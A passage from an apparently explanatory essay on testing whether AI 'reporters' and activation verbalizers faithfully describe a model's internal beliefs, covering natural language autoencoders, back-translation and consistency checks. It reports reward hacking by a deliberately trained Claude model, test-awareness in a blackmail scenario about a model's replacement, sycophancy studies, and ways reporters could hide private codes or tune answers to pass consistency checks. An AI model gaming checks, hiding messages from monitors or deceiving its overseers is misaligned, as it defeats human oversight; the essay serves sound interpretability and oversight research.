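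The verbalizers must still have used the activations, because they hadn't seen the text that mentioned the country. But they could have recovered the country's name from the activations and then supplied the currency themselves. Li and colleagues showed that this was feasible by training another model to reconstruct the text from the activations. An ordinary Llama model that answered from the reconstructed text also averaged about 0.64. High scores on these questions therefore show that activations contain the text, but not that a verbalizer can report anything the predictor added to it.

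To test whether a verbalizer uses its own knowledge or the predictor's, the researchers taught predictors facts about people who don't exist, such as their country of origin and favourite food. In the first set, the facts fitted each person's name, so many of them could be guessed from the name alone. The fine-tuned Llama verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time. In the second set, the researchers shuffled the facts between people, and its accuracy fell to 3%. Across the attributes, verbalizers reading activations from a predictor trained on the shuffled facts named the unshuffled facts more accurately than the shuffled ones, even though that predictor had never learned the unshuffled facts. This is strong evidence that the verbalizers were guessing from the names.

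In the third set, both the people and their attributes were invented. The verbalizers scored zero on all six attributes, although the researchers had checked that the predictor had learned the facts. They then taught the invented facts to the verbalizer instead of the predictor. The fine-tuned verbalizer gave the invented answers between 12% and 45% of the time, depending on the attribute. A faithful verbalizer would never have given them, because the predictor knew nothing about these people.

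The zeros may be partly due to the predictor. The gap between open and yes-or-no questions in *Activation Oracles* appeared in tests on the same sort of invented people, which suggests that fine-tuning may not firmly encode such facts in a model's activations. That wouldn't explain the verbalizer's errors in the reversed experiment, where it reported facts that the predictor had never been exposed to.

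Li and colleagues suggest a better test, in which testers would collect questions that the predictor and the verbalizer answer differently, then give the verbalizer the predictor's activations. If the verbalizer switches to the predictor's answer, it is probably reading the activations.

A test with hidden words also shows the value of comparing against an outsider. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models to give hints about a secret word without saying it. With ten attempts per model, a technique that reads likely next words from a middle layer identified the secret word as its first choice for 35% of the models, or 75% if it could list five words. Another language model, given only the hints, identified the word for 95% of them. The activations clearly contained the word, but without this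 comparison, people could have overestimated what the internal technique added.

Testers can also substitute the wrong source to check whether the description depends on it. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes models that researchers altered to give each its own target word. The verbalizer seemed especially good at detecting the word "book". But in one family of models, "book" also appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with a different target. A verbalizer that always mentions books would be right about every model with the target "book", even if it couldn't detect the target.

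In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) made verbalizers more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable. They say that possible text reconstruction still makes such verbalizers hard to evaluate, and they released a set of tests to help.

### Changing only the listener

Researchers can also use the belief-change test for speakers to check a reporter for drift, ideally restoring the same activations each time. Recent experiments are less controlled because they change the prompt of an ordinary chatbot, which has to form a belief and report it at the same time.

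A wrong opinion in the prompt can make a model much less accurate. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) put a mistaken "memory" of the user before a factual question, and the accuracy of one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, fell from 56.1% to 40.2%. But the model might have treated the memory as evidence, as a person would if a friend sounded sure of something.

*BASIL* (2025) separates these explanations with a third condition, in which the same opinion belongs to somebody other than the user. Suppose a model gives a false claim a probability of 0.2 when nobody has an opinion, 0.4 when a third party believes it, and 0.5 when the user does. *BASIL* compares log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which rise from −1.39 to −0.41 to 0 in this example. Adding anybody's opinion accounts for 0.98 of the total rise of 1.39, and only the remaining 0.41, which comes from the opinion being the user's, looks like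 deference to the listener.

The user is both a source of information and the audience for the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested the effect of the audience on four recent models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. They took questions the models answered correctly and added that the user believed a wrong answer. They told the model either that the user would see its reply and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it.

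The user's mistake pulled the models towards the wrong answer by similar amounts in both conditions. The models hadn't simply ignored the instructions. To check that the models could act on the information about who was watching, the researchers also had them choose between two options, one of which earned points only if the user received the reply. These models seem to have given too much weight to what the user said, without specially adapting to being overheard.

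This is good evidence against one explanation of the models' errors, but in both conditions the model was told that its score depended only on factual correctness. A reporter that has learned to seek approval might behave differently when the audience also decides its reward, which is when drift would arise.

Other results from Shapira and colleagues support the explanation in terms of evidence. Models followed a false claim far more often when it came from an apparently reliable source, such as a textbook, than when it came from the user. Less deferential models also tended to be more stubborn. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When the answer came from a trustworthy source, the rates were 27% and 98%, although changing the answer would have been right on half of those questions.

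Developers who want an assistant to keep its answer when a listener disagrees face a trade-off, because the assistant should also be open to correction. This trade-off largely disappears for a reporter, which is meant to state what the predictor represents. Neither the owner's opinion nor a textbook is evidence about that, so the reporter's claim should stay the same if the activations haven't changed.

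Testers should vary other information about the listener as well as the listener's stated opinion. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models news items about American policy disputes and asked for commentary. Some prompts stated an opinion in the first person, and others only named the user's political group. A panel of AI judges rated each response on a scale from −10 (left) to +10 (right).

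The label alone shifted every model towards the views expected of that group. The models most affected by labels tended to be the least affected by stated opinions, with a rank correlation of −0.76. Kimi K2.5's responses to right-wing and left-wing labels differed by 15.8 points, but its responses moved slightly away from opinions that users stated. Llama 3.3 70B had a gap of only 4.6 points for labels but 10.3 for opinions. A test that used only opinions would have missed Kimi's adaptation to labels. The questions were about policy and had no correct answer, so the results don't show how far a label would shift a report of fact.

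Personal details had less effect in tests on questions with known answers. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026), users' opinions cut accuracy on philosophy questions by an average of 14 percentage points without personalization and 15 with it. For eight of the nine models, personalization did not significantly change how often the model agreed with a user's mistake.

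If a description of the listener changes the model's answers, testers still need to know whether the details of the description mattered. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a control that compares a prompt with no description of the user, one with the right description, and one with a description of someone as different from the user as possible. If the wrong description has the same effect as the right one, the model is reacting to the presence of a description rather than to that particular person.

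Tests should count refusals separately from false answers. *Who's Asking?* (2025) examines how models answer the same factual questions for different kinds of people. In 229 cases, a model withheld what it knew because of what it inferred about the user's intentions, and a user who claimed to be a skilled safecracker was likely to be refused even on unrelated questions. The vault's reporter might have good reason to refuse a safecracker, and a refusal, unlike a false "the diamond is safe", at least lets the listener know that something is missing.

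### Questions that nobody can answer yet

Researchers can score a question on which the model and the listener disagree only if someone knows the answer. They usually create the disagreement by withholding something they know from the listener. Mallen and colleagues explain that experiments on questions beyond human experts aren't practical, because there would be nothing to score the answers against.

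A best-inference reporter, which reasons from the footage using human concepts, can therefore pass. The swaps that would expose it rely on physics that people don't know, so the testers can't write questions about them.

Planted facts, like Li and colleagues' fantasy people, provide a slightly stronger test. A reporter can't work out a person's favourite food from a made-up name, so if it answers correctly, it must have taken the answer from the predictor. But people wrote these facts in ordinary words, so a reporter could learn to read facts of that kind and go back to reasoning from the footage whenever the predictor uses a concept that people lack.

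Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of the worry. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, training may produce an agent that simulates the evaluation, provided the training method doesn't favor any one of the agents that do equally well in training. Adding disagreement items to the training set covers more situations, but the same problem remains in the situations it still doesn't cover.

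Cooney and colleagues also point to a circularity. To show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, testers need some way to detect the belief. They can therefore build test cases only from beliefs that are detectable in at least one setting, and a method that passes these tests may still fail on beliefs that are better hidden.

An experiment can answer some questions about the predictor itself, even when nobody knows the answer beforehand. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests whether a hint in the prompt caused a model's answer by running the model again without the hint. The paper describes this as sidestepping the problem of latent knowledge for that one question. But rerunning the predictor won't show whether it represents a swap that no person could recognise.

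The testers could also save the activations and reports, and wait. If physicists discover the transistor quirk in five years, old reports about vaults it affected will become disagreement items, provided the saved activations show that the predictor knew about the quirk. The best-inference reporter would fail these items, but the owner would already have relied on that reporter for five years.

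## Back-translation from the report to the model's internal state

Back-translation can test a report even when nobody knows the right answer. Someone reconstructs the source from the translation alone and compares the result with the original. For an AI reporter, the original is the predictor's activations, which engineers can save and compare number by number even though they can't interpret them.

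### Back-translating questionnaires

The method is best known from psychology and health research, where a question has to mean the same thing to respondents in different countries. Brislin, in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research* (1970), studied 94 bilingual people at the University of Guam, who together covered ten languages and translated or back-translated six essays. In the procedure Coulthard (2013) describes in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, one bilingual person translates the questionnaire, and a second, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back. The researcher then has two versions in a language they can read, and asks the translators about any differences.

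For a survey in Laos in the early 1960s, a researcher called Fink couldn't find anyone competent to translate from English into Lao, so he had the questions translated through Thai in both directions. Some came back significantly changed. He revised the English and checked the intermediate versions for problems.

A mismatch can be the second translator's fault, which a conversation will usually reveal. It is more serious when a bad translation returns the original. Brislin gave three ways this could happen:

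- **Shared rules.** Both translators may exchange the same two words out of habit, though the words aren't equivalent. His example was "amigo" and "friend".
- **Repair.** The second translator may make sense of a poor translation. If the translated question amounts to "You are sad how much times?", a sensible person will still return "How often do you feel sad?"
- **Borrowed grammar.** The first translator may keep the grammar of the source language. This makes the text easy to translate back but useless to people who speak only the other language.

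Coulthard, a medical translator, thinks researchers should abandon back-translation. He had two expert translators work on a health questionnaire, then commissioned a back-translation of a preliminary draft. It missed many of the problems the experts had already discussed and revealed no new ones. This was one trial by a critic of the method, but it supports his advice to hire good translators instead. The vault's owner can't follow that advice because no one can read activations fluently.

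### Why a human simulator should do badly

Suppose the camera records identical footage on two nights. On the first, the predictor represents a real diamond, and on the second, a perfect fake. A human simulator gives the same report both times. Anyone who tries to recover the activations from the report alone must therefore make the same guess for both nights, and will be wrong about at least one. A direct translator's reports differ, so they allow two different guesses.

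Suppose one activation is 1 when the predictor represents a swap and 0 when it doesn't, and that a swap happens on half of all nights. With the simulator's reports, the best single guess is 0.5, and the average squared error is 0.25. With a direct translator's reports, the error is zero. The test penalises the simulator for leaving out what the predictor represents, without anyone having to know whether the diamond is real.

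The penalty depends on how often swaps happen. If only one night in a hundred has a swap, the best single guess is 0.01 and the average squared error is about 0.0099, roughly a twenty-fifth of what it was. The activations also contain thousands of other numbers, and a report of limited length can't cover them all. A reporter trained to help reconstruct the activations will mention whatever accounts for most of their variation, which may be the lighting. Engineers could include many more tampering plans in the training data, but they would have to find plans in which the predictor detects the tampering.

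### The 2022 proposal

Many entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest proposed training a reporter by rewarding it when its answers helped a second AI with some task. According to the Center, the task was most often to guess the predictor's activations, but some entrants had the second AI forecast future observations.

One version uses the reporter's answers as a bottleneck inside the predictor. The first part of the predictor receives the early footage and the plan. The second part has to forecast the later footage, but its only information about the vault comes from the reporter's answers to its questions. If a good forecast depends on information about an unfamiliar transistor quirk, a reporter that gives the answers a person would give will omit what the second part needs, and the forecast will be worse.

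Forecasts may get worse when everything has to pass through human language. The second part could also use only answers about what the early footage looked like and infer the rest itself, so it wouldn't need honest answers about the diamond.

Hidden codes are a harder problem. A reporter can convey information through its phrasing, such as "the diamond is safe" on one night and "the diamond's safe" on another. It can also use its answers to questions whose answers people don't know. If the reporter is free to answer arbitrarily, twenty such yes-or-no questions can carry any of 2²⁰ (about a million) messages. The second AI learns the code, but the answers the owner reads are false or meaningless.

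Entrants suggested removing variations in phrasing, allowing only a few possible answers, and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. The Center replied that a reporter might still encode information in its choice of a complete, consistent story that fits the footage. For example, it could use its answer to a question about the far side of the moon, which has no bearing on anything in the vault. Engineers could exclude that question, but they can hardly avoid asking whether someone tampered with the camera. The footage often leaves this open too, so a reporter could use its answer as part of the code.

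The Center gave prizes to proposals that only this last objection could defeat. It thought the objection relied on a substantial extra assumption, because an efficient code made of consistent stories may be very hard to find.

### Natural language autoencoders

In May 2026, Anthropic published a working system of the same general kind, called a natural language autoencoder. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. In this one, the compressed form is a passage of English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built these autoencoders for three Claude models, using activations from about two-thirds of the way through each model.

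The verbalizer starts as a copy of the predictor. Its prompt is a request to describe an activation, and the activation replaces one of the words in the prompt. The verbalizer then writes four or five snippets of text.

The reconstructor is another copy of the predictor, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It receives the description, but neither the activation nor the text the predictor was processing. A final learned step converts the reconstructor's activation at the end of the description into a guess at the original activation.

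If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the guess, the loss is the squared distance between them:

‖h − ĥ‖²

This is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. To make the loss easier to interpret, the researchers compare it with the loss from ignoring the description and always guessing the average activation. The fraction of variance explained is

1 − (average loss with the description) / (average loss from guessing the average)

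If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.50 and the reconstructor reduces it to 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A perfect reconstruction would score 1.

Training has two stages. An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because the model has never received one of its own activations in place of a word. So in the first stage, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. They then fine-tuned the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to produce activations from the summaries. After this stage, the fraction of variance explained was typically 0.3 to 0.4.

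In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of an activation, and each receives a higher reward the closer the reconstructor's output is to the original. The reconstructor is trained at the same time, by comparing its reconstructions with the real activations. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from moving too far from the writing style it learned from the summaries. By the end of training, the fraction had risen to between 0.6 and 0.8.

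Those figures leave 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained. Whether the unexplained part matters depends on what it contains. If a swap accounted for 0.1% of the variation, every description could omit it and the score would hardly change.

### Looking for hidden codes

The reconstruction loss doesn't require readable English. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To check the finished systems' descriptions for codes, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote them and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, and this effect didn't grow during training. Removing contradictions or summarising a description in two or three sentences did much more damage, but those changes also remove information,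 so the damage isn't good evidence of a code.

The results are evidence against codes made of word choice or punctuation, because translation into French would destroy most of them. A code made of false claims would survive, since the translation preserves what the report claims. If the verbalizer outputs "the text mentions a king" whenever the predictor represents a swap, the French version will contain the same claim.

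Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found codes of roughly this kind in small artificial systems. The texts were made by filling in blanks in templates, such as the details of a story, so Dingeto knew the correct content of every activation. In all five runs with standard training, the verbalizer and reconstructor developed what Dingeto calls private codes, in which a reconstruction depended on a false statement.

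Dingeto exposed the codes by substituting a reconstructor that had never trained with that verbalizer. For the coded details, the share of statements that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True statements still improved the reconstruction, so the drop wasn't simply due to a worse reconstructor.

These codes present the same problem as Brislin's "amigo" and "friend". His second translator works separately from the first, but the reconstructor is trained alongside the verbalizer and corrected against the original after every guess, so the two can easily develop private conventions.

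*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a test on larger, publicly released systems in which one model's reconstructor read descriptions written for another model. The descriptions remained usable, but with a loss equivalent to 20% to 60% of the improvement from reinforcement learning. At least some of what they convey therefore doesn't depend on a private convention. The loss could come from such a convention or from real differences between the models.

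### Reports of an unspoken suspicion

Developers test models for dangerous behaviour, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him and never mentioned suspecting a test, but the verbalizer's description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

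To check such descriptions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues varied factors that should strengthen or weaken the suspicion. They took descriptions at 50 random points in each response and counted the response as suspicious if any of them referred to a test.

The descriptions flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding conversations, both about designing tests. They flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 sets of tests, and in 7 of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion.

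The second manipulation altered the activations directly. The researchers took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt saying that the model was being tested and its activations on a matched prompt. They then added this difference to the model's activations, or subtracted it from them, while the model worked. Adding it made the descriptions mention tests more often on all six sets they tried, and subtracting it had the opposite effect.

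For the third, they had Claude rewrite test questions to look more natural. For example, a chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just run the experiment and wanted help interpreting the result. Across eleven sets of tests, the descriptions mentioned tests as often as before or less often, although several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

The percentages are shares of responses flagged, not estimates of how suspicious the model was. With 50 descriptions per response, if one description in a thousand mentioned tests by chance, about 5% of responses would be flagged. The method can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, the model openly voiced suspicion in more responses than the method flagged.

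Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use, but not that the experiments show this state to be a *belief* about being tested. A state that represented artificial-looking prompts or the format of exam questions would respond the same way.

The objection is strongest against the first and third manipulations, which change the text. A person who read an exam question would guess that it came from a test, so a verbalizer that recovered the question from the activation could infer the same thing on its own. The second manipulation is harder to explain this way, because the prompts stay the same and the added numbers come from a statement about testing. But those numbers might represent the topic of testing rather than the belief "I am being tested".

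Another experiment used a description to change the model's behaviour. A prompt asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but also contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model usually gave an even number. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the edit works much like a new instruction in the prompt.

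### Invented details

Many of the details in the descriptions are wrong. Given a passage about Korean historical records, Anthropic's verbalizer named a source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about a passage's theme were right more often than claims about its details, and claims that recurred at several points in a text were more reliable than those that appeared once.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, although one might expect reconstruction to discourage invention. When they deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than losing a false one, though the pattern was noisy.

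In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three smaller open models and found that confabulation rose as reconstruction improved. They also examined four systems that Anthropic had released for open models. An AI judge split each description into assertions, compared them with the source text, and rated between 76.3% and 92.6% of them as unsupported or contradicted.

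The two findings about training needn't conflict, since they come from different predictors and judges. Neither shows that better reconstruction makes descriptions more accurate.

The descriptions in Lek and colleagues' study were still informative. A judge that saw only a description from one of the released systems could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One source text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the singer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". All three are wrong, but they correctly indicate that a real name belongs there, and two look a little like "Grizzell". A reconstructor could use those clues, much as Brislin's second translator repairs a bad sentence.

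Dingeto changed details one at a time in descriptions from a released system and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Only about 2% of the 1,517 specific claims had a noticeable effect. The true proportion is probably higher, because the same kind of test often missed a topic that the activation was known to contain, and several details might matter together even if none matters alone. Still, a reconstruction can be good while leaving most of the individual claims unchecked.

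All these rates measure whether the input text supports the claims, not whether they match the predictor's beliefs. Lek and colleagues excluded claims about the model's hidden computation or about text still to come, because the input text couldn't confirm or refute them. In the vault example, a similar judge would compare each report with the footage, so it would mark "the diamond is a fake" as unsupported and give a human simulator a perfect score.

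An unsupported claim could therefore be a faithful report of something the predictor added. But this is unlikely to explain most of the errors, because it is hard to believe that the predictor represented the singer as having three different wrong names.

### What a single guess can't reward

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the fact that the reconstructor must produce a single guess. Their example is an activation that is an arrow of length 1, equally likely to point right, left, up or down. A correct description of the arrow as horizontal rules out half of the possibilities.

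The reconstructor still has to output one arrow. If it guesses "right", the squared error is 0 when the arrow points right and 4 when it points left, an average of 2. Without any description, the same guess gives errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the statement earns no reward even though it is true and useful.

In general, for arrows of length 1, the lowest average error is

2 − 2‖μ‖

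where μ is the average of the arrows that remain possible. Right and left cancel, so μ is zero. Had the description said "right or up", it would also have ruled out half of the possibilities, but μ would be (0.5, 0.5), with a length of about 0.71, and the error would fall to about 0.59. The reward depends on where the average lies, so two equally informative descriptions can earn very different amounts.

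Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description, and the reconstructor must remove the noise. In their example, the true arrow points right, but the noisy copy lies between right and up. Without a description, the chances are about 51% for right and 44% for up. Adding the word "horizontal" rules out up and raises the chance of right to more than 95%. The description now improves the reconstruction, so it earns a reward.

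When the noisy copy contains almost no noise, it reveals the answer and the description adds nothing, while pure noise leaves the reconstructor making a single guess at the average again. Flow-NLA therefore adds up the errors over a wide range of noise levels. The table shows the percentage of assertions that the source text contradicted or didn't support.

| Predictor | Anthropic's released system | Lek and colleagues' rerun | Flow-NLA |
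|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | – | – |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | – | – |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful to the judge as those from the reruns, so the improvement didn't come from leaving out useful content. But most of the assertions were still unsupported. The new reward favours whatever makes the activation easier to recover, and a false statement can do that too. Lek and colleagues also caution that other differences between the runs may explain part of the improvement.

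### The reconstructor as a listener

Back-translation removes the most direct cause of drift by taking the human judge out of the reward. A verbalizer is not rewarded for reporting that the diamond is safe when the activation represents a swap. But the reconstructor is also a listener, and reinforcement learning adapts the verbalizer to produce whatever the reconstructor can decode, which might be plain English, a vague theme or a private code.

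Human beliefs can still enter through the summaries used in the first stage of training. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote them without access to the activations, so they record what an intelligent reader would infer from the text, which is almost exactly what a human simulator reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that their instructions for the summaries are deliberately leading, and that this must introduce unknown biases.

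Reinforcement learning could correct such a bias where the activations contradict it, but much of the bias may remain. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* describes an experiment in which a verbalizer started from implausible summaries instead of the usual ones. Its final fraction of variance explained was 0.68, compared with 0.70 for the normal version, but an AI judge found 0.7% of its claims plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal version. Two verbalizers can evidently reach nearly the same score while making very different claims, and those claims depend partly on the summaries they started from.

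The best evidence that a verbalizer can report information that isn't in the text comes from a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to exploit flaws in the AI that scored its answers. The model had learned about these flaws from an invented Oxford study, and it often put chocolate in recipes as a result. When AI investigators read the verbalizer's descriptions of the model's activations, some found references to known flaws in the scoring, which nobody could have inferred from a recipe.

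However, the verbalizer started as a copy of the same model, so it had learned about the study too. It might have recognised the recipe and supplied the explanation from its own knowledge. Withholding the activations, the control for own-knowledge substitution, would help to show how much of the explanation came from them. (Comparing several independent reports would be another check.)

A more direct test for drift would use the two nights with identical footage. The verbalizer describes both activations, and a reconstructor that has never trained with it tries to match each description to the right night. If the verbalizer were a human simulator, its descriptions would be interchangeable, so the reconstructor would match them correctly only half the time. If the reconstructor trained with the verbalizer succeeded where the independent one failed, that would suggest a private code. But the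 independent reconstructor might also fail to understand a faithful description of a swap if it was trained on summaries by readers who never recognised one.

Brislin also described decentering, in which researchers may rewrite the original questionnaire when part of it won't translate well. Dingeto similarly changes the source by training the predictor so that a simple probe can read chosen facts from its activations. In the artificial systems, new verbalizers then stated those facts almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. In Pythia-160M, a small language model, a probe could read the facts reliably, but a new verbalizer stated them correctly only about 45% of the time.

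Probes can then check a verbalizer's claims without relying on the reconstructor. When Dingeto edited descriptions to contain false claims while keeping the reconstruction score high, the probe still separated true claims from false ones with an AUROC of 0.95. Without the extra training, a probe did no better than chance. However, the method needs correct labels for every fact it is meant to expose, and people can't supply them for a swap they wouldn't recognise.

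## Comparing reports with one another and with the model's behaviour

The Pro Bono Desk Manual's *The Role of Interpreters in the Courts* explains that a lawyer who challenges an interpreter's translation needs information from another interpreter or from someone fluent in the source language. The vault's owner has no such person to consult, but can still compare the reporter's answers with one another and with what the model does. Experience with interpreters suggests that these comparisons can miss some errors.

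### Second interpreters and relays

If a court recorded the testimony, a bilingual person can replay each sentence. This avoids the memory lapses that made people in Gile's classroom miss flagrant errors, but any correction may come after the jury has reached a verdict.

A second interpreter in the room can correct errors immediately. The US court interpreters' association, NAJIT (2026), recommends team interpreting for legal proceedings that may need more than 30 minutes of continuous simultaneous interpreting, or 60 minutes of consecutive. One member interprets while the other listens to both languages for errors, omissions and additions. If the second interpreter hears a serious error, the two confer and correct the record in the team's name. Lawyers taking testimony outside court sometimes bring in a "check interpreter" instead. According to NAJIT's *When Your “Check Interpreter” Becomes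 Your “Team Interpreter”*, the check interpreter's job is to find fault with the first interpreter.

Neither arrangement helps much with errors that both interpreters would make. NAJIT advises teams to agree beforehand on terms that will recur. This keeps the testimony consistent, but if the team agrees on a wrong term, it will sound right to both members. Suppose the first interpreter makes 20 errors, 15 from tiredness and 5 from the agreed terms, and the second catches 80% of the errors from tiredness and none of the others. The record then has 8 errors instead of 20, 3 from tiredness and 5 from the agreed terms, but the interpreters now agree on most of them.

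In relay interpreting, the second interpreter's errors add to the first's, according to the University of Vigo's website Linkterpreting. In the earlier case, only one interpreter understands a Finnish speech, and a German colleague works from that interpreter's English. If each keeps 95% of the claims they hear, and their losses are unrelated, about 90% of the speaker's claims reach the German listeners. A French interpreter working from the same English would repeat its mistakes, so agreement between the French and the German is no evidence that the English was right. An owner who has one AI summarise another's reports is also relying on a relay. Pöchhacker, in an overview of relay interpreting, calls the state of research on it "regrettably modest".

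### Nearly identical cases

Christiano and colleagues suggest running the predictor on many plans and penalising a reporter whose answers are inconsistent with one another. The simplest comparison uses two nearly identical plans that both involve tampering, but a person could see the tampering in only one. A human simulator reports the tampering only in that plan.

Suppose that in both plans a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, and that the predictor gives each swap a probability of 0.9. In the first plan, a lamp stays on and the camera catches the thief's shadow. In the second, the machinery turns the lamp off a second earlier, so there is no shadow. The owner initially gives a swap a probability of 0.01. If the shadow is evidence as strong as the film of an open theft in the earlier example, it raises the owner's probability to about 0.99. Without the shadow, the owner's probability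 stays at 0.01.

| Reported probability of a swap | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp on | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Lamp off | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Difference | 0 | 0.98 |

The owner only needs to doubt that one second of lamplight could change the chance of a swap by 0.98, and can do so without knowing whether there was a swap in the second plan. If the owner thinks the lamp might account for a difference of 0.05, the engineers can add the remaining 0.93 to the simulator's loss. Someone has to choose the 0.05 allowance carefully, because small changes sometimes have large effects. For example, if the thief refuses to enter a lit room, a direct translator should report very different probabilities for the two plans.

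This comparison works only for tricks that people can sometimes see, but Christiano and colleagues also describe a check for tricks that people never recognise. In their example, a plan repeatedly accesses one location in a computer's memory, which can corrupt nearby locations and help to disable the camera. People can tell that the plan does this but don't know why it matters, so they give tampering a probability of 1%, while the predictor gives it 49%. Separately, there is a 1% chance that the vault's machinery stops a robber from taking the diamond. The diamond looks safe on film if the machinery stops the robber, the plan tampers with the camera, or both happen.

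Out of 10,000 such plans, the diamond looks safe in about 4,951. A person would consider tampering and a successful defence equally unlikely beforehand, so a human simulator that settles on one explanation per plan uses each about half the time. It hardly ever uses both, because either is enough to explain why the diamond looks safe.

| Reports for 10,000 plans | Direct translator | Human simulator |
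|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 4,900 | 2,488 |
| Diamond safe | 100 | 2,488 |
| Both | 49 | 25 |
| Both, if the two were unrelated | 49 | 619 |

(Christiano and colleagues give the simulator's figure for both as 0.5%, which is its share of the plans where the diamond looks safe.)

The engineers show these tallies to a person, who judges how plausible they are. Tampering and a safe diamond almost never occur together in the simulator's reports, even though accessing a computer's memory shouldn't prevent the diamond from being safe. This pattern is typical of someone who starts from a picture and looks for one explanation of it.

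### Answers that fit together and are still wrong

An ordinary human simulator processes one plan at a time and has no information about which other plans the engineers will compare it with. Keeping its answers consistent would take extra computation, and Christiano and colleagues hoped that honest answering might therefore take less computation than simulating a human.

The counterexample is a reporter that starts with the human simulator's answers and adjusts them until any suspicious patterns disappear. In the memory example, it could report tampering in about 2,895 plans, a safe diamond in about 2,895, and both in about 838. Two unrelated events would coincide about that often, so the reports pass the check, even though the reporter has declared the diamond safe 29 times as often as the predictor would.

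To adjust its answers in the right direction, the reporter needs information about where people's expectations differ from the predictor's. Running the predictor many times to get this information could take more computation than translating honestly. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reporter could use an intermediate model instead. If this model is twice the size of the human's Bayes net, and the predictor's net is a trillion times the size of the human's, the reporter can run the intermediate model many times with relatively little computation.

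However, an intermediate model won't understand every trick the predictor understands. On plans that use the tricks it doesn't understand, the cheating reporter couldn't identify which patterns to hide, and a direct translator would do better on the check. The cheating reporter could still score better overall if it were enough faster and simpler to outweigh those penalties. Christiano and colleagues say that their argument is far from conclusive and that some consistency check may well give translators a large advantage. But they doubt that consistency alone is enough, because more than one consistent account usually fits the evidence.

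Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's contest instead proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change with the predictor's state, because a human simulator gives the same answer for two vaults with identical footage even when only one has been robbed. But this would also reward the random-seed reporter described earlier, which uses the predictor's state only to pick at random among plausible stories.

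Suppose there are 100 pairs of vaults, where the two vaults in each pair have identical footage but exactly one has been robbed. A person would give each vault a 0.5 probability of having been robbed. The random-seed reporter gives different answers for the two vaults in about 50 of the pairs, and in about 25 of those it reports a robbery in the wrong vault. A reward for different answers would credit all 50. The reporter would also pass a test of whether changing the activations changes the report.

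Checking for patterns across plans works better here. The human simulator in the table of 10,000 plans has to pick one story for each plan, and if it uses the predictor's state to choose, it is a random-seed reporter. Its explanations still don't occur together for the same plan, whatever the source of its random choices.

Engineers could train many reporters on different data and keep the ones that agree, but the Center points out that this can only help if some of them are already direct translators. Human simulators also agree with one another, even when they are wrong.

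### Inferring belief from choices

Many AI systems make decisions as well as answer questions, so testers can infer a belief from the decisions and compare it with the model's report. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested whether one number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict the model's responses to many different prompts.

The study tested models on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, a model gave three probability estimates and made 13 decisions.

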